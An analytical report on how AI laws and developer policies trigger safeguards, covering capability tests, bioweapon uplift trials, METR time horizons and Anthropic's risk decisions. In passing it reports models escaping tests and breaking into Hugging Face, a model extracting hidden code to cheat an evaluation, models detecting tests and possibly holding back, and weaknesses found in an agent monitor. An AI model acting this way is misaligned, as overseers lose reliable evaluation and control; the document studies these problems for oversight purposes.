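The Commission considers seven criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the size of the model and its training data, its test results, autonomy and number of users. One criterion has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption could cover a cheap but popular model, but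 not a dangerous one with few customers. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

The two corrections are unlikely to work equally well, because developers have a reason to seek only one of them. A developer that thinks its model is a false alarm has a strong reason to say so and holds all the evidence, while one whose model falls below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it. In insurance it is the other way round, since a government that receives nothing after a disaster will complain loudly. The Act partly makes up for this by letting a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal alert. But someone has to look for missed models, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of developers exceed an outdated threshold, their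 notifications will take up the same staff's time.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the definition excludes models in research or development "before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap for models like the ones that OpenAI had not intended to release, which escaped from its tests and broke into Hugging Face.

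The guidelines suggest otherwise, since they start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of its main training run and call for notice before then. This covers a model that its developer plans to sell, but it's less clear whether it covers one the developer plans to keep in-house. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. California's law is clearer because its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

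### Tiers that developers define for themselves

The laws use compute to determine which developers have duties, but they mostly let the companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

In the EU, developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a code of practice, which requires them to define their own tiers of risk. The code also requires them to divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. California similarly requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50's summary.

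These rules turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, but they don't specify an index or a trigger level. Two companies could follow the same code and set quite different tiers for a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Leaving this to developers is defensible while nobody agrees on the right tests, and it lets them update the tiers faster than a legislature could. But a regulator can more easily check that a tier exists than that it is strict enough.

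### Deaths, dollars and incidents

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum lists the conduct that concerns the law, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escape from a developer's control.

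That summary gives the harm threshold as "50 or more people", but the statute says "more than 50", which could matter if there were exactly 50 victims.

These numbers describe harms that a developer must anticipate in its framework, so a company applies them by forecasting what its AI model might do. Although they look like a parametric trigger, the developer must act before the harm occurs. Unlike a contract with a modelled-loss trigger, SB 53 doesn't specify a model for making this forecast. Even after a disaster, somebody would have to add up the damage and decide how much the AI had contributed.

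The duty to report an incident depends on a different term, "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days to report one and New York will allow 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A New York report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of reference works for insurers. The EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and Article 55 sets no fixed number of days.

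An incident is better evidence of danger than a count of operations, because something has gone wrong. But a duty triggered by an incident starts only after that has happened, and the regulator may depend on the developer to reveal it. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Gao reports. Investors in Jamaica's catastrophe bond did not depend on disclosure in this way, because the Hurricane Center tracks storms whether or not anyone reports them. New York's reporting system will at least accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

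## How well do capability tests track danger?

Nobody can directly test whether an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. A developer infers from a test score what the model can do, then what a real person could do with its help, and then how likely that is to end in harm. Each inference can overstate or understate the danger, which adds basis risk.

| Inference | How it can cause a missed event | How it can cause a false alarm |
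|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | Testers fail to get the model's best work out of it | The model finds a shortcut to the expected answer |
| From ability to what a user can do | Users later get better tools or learn to ask better questions | The test leaves out the hardest parts of the real task |
| From what a user can do to harm | More people try than anyone expected | The people who could do it don't want to, or can't get the materials |

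### Getting a model's best work out of it

Without good elicitation, a model might refuse a virology question it could have answered, or fail a long task because nobody gave it a search tool. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested versions without the usual safeguards, so they wouldn't refuse. It gave them search and biology tools, let them reason at length, and rewrote its prompts after studying their failures. Even so, on one virology task the finished models scored higher than the versions prepared for testing.

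Scores also depend on how many attempts a test allows. On a second virology task, Opus 4 scored 72 percent on a measure that gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds. If all the items were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that score would correspond to a success rate of about 22 percent per attempt. The higher figure is fairer for a user who can recognise a correct answer among five, which a novice often can't.

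Scores can also be too high. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. If a model deliberately holds back, its score can understate what it is able to do.

### Why Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The safeguards included filters to block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could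 not rule out the need for these safeguards, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time applied the stricter standard to any model that had reached the threshold, and also to any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic described its decision as proactive, but under this policy, doubt about a model's capabilities was enough to trigger the stricter standard.

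Most of Anthropic's tests could show that a model was below a threshold ("rule-out" tests), and far fewer could show that it had crossed one ("rule-in" tests). Rule-in tests typically involve human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. These trials are slow and difficult to run. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies to have run one.

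In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. The table shows these results alongside some of the other biological tests.

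| Test | Levels chosen by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score as a multiple of the internet group's | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it | Above it |

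Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit. That judgment seems right because the groups were so small. Anthropic gave the scores of both the internet group and the Opus 4 group a margin of 13 points. If those margins describe uncertainty about the averages, the internet group's true average could have been as low as 12 percent, and the Opus 4 group's score of 63 percent would then be more than five times as high.

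The trial also had little chance of showing that a model was dangerous, though it could help to clear one. Once the internet group had scored 25 percent, no score by the Claude users could have reached the level Anthropic had chosen for significant extra risk. A perfect plan from every Claude user would have given only four times the internet group's score. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw gain of 0.8, presumably meaning 80 percentage points, but only 75 points were available.

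The other results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one virology task and fell short of it on the other. Every plan in the trial contained critical failures. Deloitte's biosecurity experts spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that its errors would have stopped many real attackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of an attempt to synthesise something like COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

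The image questions were no help because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts' average on them, although Anthropic had judged that model to be safely below the threshold. Testers call such a test saturated because new models do so well on it that it no longer separates them.

Opus 4 was in the grey zone, where the evidence can't show whether risk is low or high. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. Nine months later the safeguards were still in place, and Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high.

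### Novices in a laboratory

A more realistic test would put novices in a laboratory and see what they could do. Anthropic said it had supported an extensive trial of this kind, which it didn't name, and that the results were ambiguous. It may have meant the trial published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). That trial was the largest public one of its kind, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers.

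The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters removed. The other 76 could use only the internet.

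The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

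| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. But the group with AI models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI access, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

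That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models were safe.

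The study is better evidence that scores on biology questions overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed, but a novice may not know enough to spot a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video makes it easier to learn what healthy cells look like.

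Hong and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that participants didn't get everything they could out of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more of the same use might not have helped. A determined attacker wouldn't be limited to eight weeks or banned from working outside study hours, and weapons policies are aimed more at that attacker than at the average volunteer.

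In other respects the trial was easier than the real task. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or join the steps into one continuous process. Even a large effect would therefore not have shown that a novice could build a weapon alone.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The results came out nearly eight months after the trial began, by which time Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can't wait that long to decide whether to release a model, and by then the results are about models that have already been replaced.

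Computer-based studies need no laboratory and are easier to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from non-scientific backgrounds on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience on longer coding tasks. But these studies leave out the physical work, so they can't show whether it is a serious obstacle. Most of the experts Anthropic consulted thought hands-on knowledge was important, while some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

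### From ability to harm

Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. A trial with novices measures only the second, so even a perfect one would leave the chance of an attack unknown. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, expected harm is 1.4 times as high. If AI also leads twice as many people to try, expected harm is 2.8 times as high.

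Neither figure is much use to a company that doesn't know the starting point. When Anthropic explained its ASL-3 decision, it said it was uncertain how many potential attackers there were and how long someone would need access to a model to benefit from it. Capability thresholds mostly avoid this problem by leaving out intentions, so a threshold can work as written even when nobody is planning an attack.

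### Tests that are easier than the job

The gap between tests and real work also appears outside biology. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside AI companies with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task a model can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam had to convert scores from one index into another and the tasks differed in kind. But the direction agrees with Epoch's result. A trigger that treats an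 expert-level test score as expert-level ability will tend to give false alarms.

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically than biological attacks, because testers can build a simulated network and let a model attack it. Nobody can build an equally realistic and harmless version of a biological attack.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection of tasks to 228, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded collection as nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task, its score sets a minimum on its ability but no maximum, and a developer needs a maximum to argue that a model is safe.

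In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

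Open-ended tasks like these leave room for improvement, so they should saturate more slowly. But somebody has to judge whether a research idea is any good, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Relying on judgment makes the result slower to obtain and harder for an outsider to reproduce, and insurers try to avoid both in a trigger.

Testing with longer tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up real work. METR notes that many software developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time taken for each task no longer shows how much the agents help.

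Even an affordable, unsaturated test may be too imprecise for a fixed trigger level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

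Newsroom America reports that horizons on METR's original chart double every four months. At that pace, a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress, so a commitment that applied at a horizon of, say, 100 hours could take effect almost five months early or late because of how METR timed its human testers. A trigger based on the rate of improvement would be less sensitive to this error, but it wouldn't measure how capable any one model was.

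### Safety buffers

A developer can allow for an imprecise test with a safety buffer, such as the sixfold buffer in effective compute in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The time this gave the company depended on the pace of progress. At a hypothetical growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would take about nine months to grow sixfold. With tests every three months, a model might fall just short of the warning level in one round and exceed it in the next, which would leave about six months to prepare safeguards. At a hypothetical rate of a hundredfold a year, sixfold growth would take less than five months, leaving less than two months to prepare.

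Neither this buffer nor the later requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" the threshold works with a saturated test. A model that gets nearly everything right may be slightly or vastly better than the test can measure, so evaluators can't tell from its score how far it is from a higher danger level.

### What a test result does to the odds

How much should a developer learn from a test that is often right but sometimes wrong? Suppose that before testing there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. The test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning that it gives a positive result for 80 percent of dangerous models, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning that it gives a negative result for 90 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

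| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Safe models (900) | 90 | 810 |

The chance that the model is dangerous is 47 percent (80 / 170) after a positive result and 2.4 percent (20 / 830) after a negative one.

Whether to act also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that failing to protect a dangerous model is 20 times as costly as adding safeguards to a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the developer should act when

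20 × p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. A positive result therefore justifies safeguards, even though the model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. A negative result clears it.

Suppose the next model is more capable, and the chance that it is dangerous is 30 percent before testing. Of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 60 of those test negative, as do 630 of the 700 safe ones. A model that tests negative therefore has a 60 / 690, or 8.7 percent, chance of being dangerous, which is still above the 4.8 percent threshold. The developer should add the safeguards whatever the result, so there is no point in running the test for this decision.

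With these error rates and costs, the test can no longer clear a model once the starting chance passes about 18 percent, even though the test is as accurate as before. To clear a model that starts at 30 percent, its sensitivity would have to rise to about 90 percent. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, which cleared Sonnet 3.7 but already expected the model's successors to be near or over the threshold soon.

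The same reasoning applies to saturation. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models pass a test, but 80 percent of safe ones now pass too. If a model's estimated chance of being dangerous is 30 percent before the test, passing raises it only to 35 percent. Failing would lower it to about 2 percent, but only one such model in seven fails.

All these numbers are invented. A developer can't measure the sensitivity of a real test for catastrophic ability without a set of models already known to be dangerous, whereas insurers can check a trigger against past storms. The starting chance and the cost ratio are also matters of judgment, but writing them down would at least let outsiders see which assumption a decision depends on.

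### Triggers based on "cannot rule out"

ASL-3 took effect because Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low enough. This kind of trigger reduces missed events, since a dangerous model won't go without safeguards just because the evidence is incomplete. But when the trigger is met, outsiders learn very little about how high the risk is. In the example that starts with a 30 percent chance of danger, the developer should act whether the test result is negative, which lowers the chance to 8.7 percent, or positive, which raises it to 77 percent.

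That may be good enough for safeguards that cost little. Anthropic reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 measures at a reasonable cost. If the response were instead a long halt to development, costing ten times as much, and the loss from a miss stayed the same, that loss would be only twice the loss from a false alarm. The developer should then act only if the probability of danger is above 33 percent. The positive result would still justify a halt, but the negative result would not, even though it leaves enough doubt to justify filtering the model's answers.

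Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would also help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its own uncertainty made its case weak. The trigger's design made this predictable, because people asked to make large sacrifices will want evidence that the danger is probable, and a company that acts early, as it should, won't have that evidence yet.

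A "cannot rule out" trigger is also hard to switch off. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if it could show that the model was below the threshold, but the model had begun to pass the tests that might have shown this.

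## Who can influence the reading, and what limits it?

Insurers like to pay on an index partly because it reduces moral hazard. Suppose a government can spend $2 million on stronger school roofs, which would cut storm damage by an average of $5 million over the life of a policy. If an insurer covers all the damage for a fixed premium, the government pays for the roofs and the insurer keeps the saving. If the insurer instead pays according to the storm's central pressure, the payout is the same whatever the roofs are like, so the government keeps the $5 million and comes out $3 million ahead. The government also gains nothing by exaggerating the damage afterwards.

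This works only if the buyer can't influence the index, but some contracts pay out on events that a company can cause whenever it likes.

### Hovnanian's planned default

A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps on Hovnanian, an American homebuilder. The two companies came to an arrangement that would have worked as follows in 2018:

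1. GSO lends to Hovnanian on better terms than the company could get elsewhere.
2. Hovnanian deliberately misses an interest payment of $1.04 million, which it can afford. One of its own subsidiaries holds the bonds, so no outside lender loses anything.
3. The missed payment meets the trigger in the swaps, and whoever sold them has to pay GSO.
4. Hovnanian also issues new long-term bonds at a low interest rate, which trade well below face value. This increases the payment, because it depends on how cheaply the company's debt is trading.

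Under the standard terms, a missed payment had to be at least $1 million, and Hovnanian's was barely large enough. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps, sued. In April the US derivatives regulator warned that such arrangements might be market manipulation. Hovnanian still missed the payment on 1 May. At the end of the month GSO and Solus settled, and Hovnanian paid before its grace period ran out.

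In 2019 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes the standard terms for these contracts, changed the definition of a default. A missed payment now counts only if it results from, or leads to, a worsening of the company's finances. That makes a default much harder to stage, but someone now has to judge why a payment was missed, not just check whether it arrived. The industry gave up some objectivity to bring the trigger closer to the harm that swaps are meant to cover.

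GSO wanted to meet a trigger, while an AI developer usually loses money by meeting one. Developers should still be able to lower the index by making a model less dangerous, for instance by leaving certain biology papers out of its training data. The index shouldn't fall because the company reworded a rule, because its staff tested the model half-heartedly, or because the model hid what it could do.

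### Pressure at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper introduced if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety policy. When version 3 came out in February 2026, he wrote that under the old version, everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons or for automating AI research, would require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could do extreme damage to the company with little benefit to the public, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

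Karnofsky's account is the best available evidence about the pressure, because he was there. But he was arguing for dropping the commitment that caused the pressure, so the pressure supported his case. He had also advised on the calls that he judged reasonable.

GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new policy, and notes that it could lead to a misleading picture of the risk. It finds a similar problem in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company relying on that clause would have had reason to argue that its own model added little to the risk, even if it added a lot.

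Anthropic didn't always give in to the incentive. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. Anthropic said acting early let it refine the protections before they were necessary. But it had much less to give up in that case. Karnofsky considered the ASL-3 protections against misuse ambitious but achievable, whereas he saw no plausible way to meet the next level's requirements in time without something close to a pause. The pressure on a risk assessment probably depends on how much the company stands to lose from the result.

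Version 3 reduces the pressure by making less depend on whether a threshold has been met. According to GovAI, when a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic is now committed to pursuing goals from its own safety roadmap, which it can revise. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met this threshold. That fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would become easier, although a single declaration can't show what Anthropic would have done under the old rules. A trigger with no burdensome consequence gives a company little reason to cheat, but it also does little to restrain the company.

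### Rules that change just before they apply

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote on the security ASL-3 requires. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, including staff with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it announced that it was applying ASL-3 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

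The footnote may simply have settled an internal disagreement. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic thought the standard covered technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available, while others had always assumed a less demanding standard. But Anthropic chose the reading that was easier for itself just before it had to comply, and at that point outsiders cannot distinguish a clarification from a weakening of the commitment. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the footnote, whereas investors could have refused if Mexico had asked to redraw the MultiCat bond's box while Hurricane Patricia was approaching.

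A second dispute was over ASL-4, which Anthropic promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the May 2025 policy contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, and it tested Opus 4 for them, but GovAI notes that it never clearly defined the safeguards. The October 2024 revision is easier to defend than the footnote because Anthropic made it seven months before it needed ASL-3.

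### Asking the staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better software around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace such a researcher within three months. It then contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely".

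| Answer | At first | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic thought that the effect of AI on its researchers' actual work might be a faster and more accurate guide than another fixed set of tasks. It included people in maintenance roles as well as heavy users of the model, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It followed up because several of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

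METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40 percent and the result would have looked just as reassuring.
- Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was a main input into the ASL-4 decision. It also labelled the key table as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
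- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- Sixteen is a small sample.

METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But selective follow-up can distort a survey even without pressure. If one person in five changes their answer when asked to think again, whichever answer they gave first, then questioning only the five people who gave worrying answers would remove one of those answers on average. About two would have been added if the other 11 people had been questioned as well.

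Anthropic also said at first that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One participant had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public version.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, made the more basic objection that a vote on whether a model has more than a 50 percent chance of having reached a threshold can't rule the threshold out, because the developer has to show that the chance is very low. thezvi also asked how many people would have had to say yes. Anthropic hadn't set a number in advance, although it expected that a model over the threshold would get "many affirmative responses". Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one thought that it could replace an entry-level researcher, according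 to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. Anthropic again concluded that its model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than before.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because people had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. It had the survey, which METR thought inadequate, though the survey happened to give an answer that METR could later accept.

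Testers can also influence a result through ordinary choices. On a task that involved speeding up code, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard set-up and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes an expert about eight hours and a 300-fold one about 40. Anthropic published both results, but an outsider who didn't know about the experimental set-up would have had no reason to ask for the higher one.

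### The model being tested

According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by thezvi, Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, and some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common when it was less aware of being tested. Anthropic found no explicit case of the model holding back in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, but acknowledged that subtle cases could easily go unnoticed.

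Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own tests and analyse the results, under time pressure. It didn't consider this a significant risk, because it had found no sign that the model had coherent dangerous goals. But an evaluator that uses a model to help test that same model has to trust it to some extent. Insurers face no comparable problem. The usual remedies for gaming, such as fines and bad publicity, may deter a company, but nobody knows how to write a contract that would deter a model.

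Anthropic counts the highest score from any version of a model. This helps if one version does badly for some odd reason, but it wouldn't help if every version underperformed.

### Why a single cut-off invites shading

Suppose that meeting a trigger costs a company 100 units, all of it incurred once its model scores 60. A company whose model scores 60 can save 100 units by finding a reason to report 59. If the cost instead rises evenly from 0 at a score of 50 to 100 at a score of 70, the same one-point change saves only 5.

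Shading a score also has costs, including the risk of getting caught. If these come to 8 per point, a company facing the single cut-off would gain by shading its score by as much as 12 points, since that would cost 96 and save 100. With the sliding scale, each point would cost 8 and save only 5, so the company would have no reason to shade its score.

If shading costs only 3 a point, however, the sliding scale gives every company scoring between 50 and 70 a reason to shade, including those that would have had no reason to under a cut-off at 60. Graduated responses therefore work best alongside something that makes shading expensive, such as outside testing. They reduce how much a company can gain from a small error in its favour, but the score still needs to be accurate.

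Safeguards are harder to divide than money, because a company can't install 5 percent of a security system. But it can respond in stages, starting with the least disruptive measures. With four equal stages, a quarter of the full response would depend on each threshold.

Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy required a written report on the risk of sabotage once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Because judging whether a model had reached that point would be difficult and subjective, Anthropic had already promised to write the report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The answers to its staff survey therefore mattered less, since the report was required either way.

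### Secret questions and outside testers

Keeping test questions secret removes one way to game the result, since a company that knows the questions could train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Secrecy also helps prevent scores that are too high because the model learned answers in training that were available online, an error Anthropic tries to guard against in its ordinary tests. But secrecy doesn't make testers try harder, and it keeps outsiders from judging whether the questions were any good. The developer may also learn the questions the first time somebody runs the test on its computers.

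If an outsider runs the tests, the company makes fewer of the choices, provided the outsider can see enough. Before autumn 2026, most outside reviewers saw only what the developer sent them. METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others. METR has also worked inside OpenAI. METR's *Updates*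 describe a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

The table compares the terms of four arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who pays | Can Anthropic redact? | Can Anthropic veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review of May 2026 | The risk report and some private documents | METR's donors | Yes | Yes |
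| METR, review of 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report only | METR's donors | Yes | Yes |
| METR, assessment of 5 November 2026 | Extensive private data | METR's donors | Yes, any non-public information | No, under the October terms |
| Accenture, announced in September 2026 | About what an employee can see | Anthropic | No standard yet | No standard yet |

### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its veto to suppress criticism. METR's May review was critical, and Anthropic let it appear without redactions. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also appeared without redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes made minor changes after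 hearing from Anthropic but didn't change their conclusions.

A company's veto over a review can affect what the reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because they know about it while writing. Anthropic therefore made a real concession when it gave up its veto. METR soon used its new freedom to publish a disagreement with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

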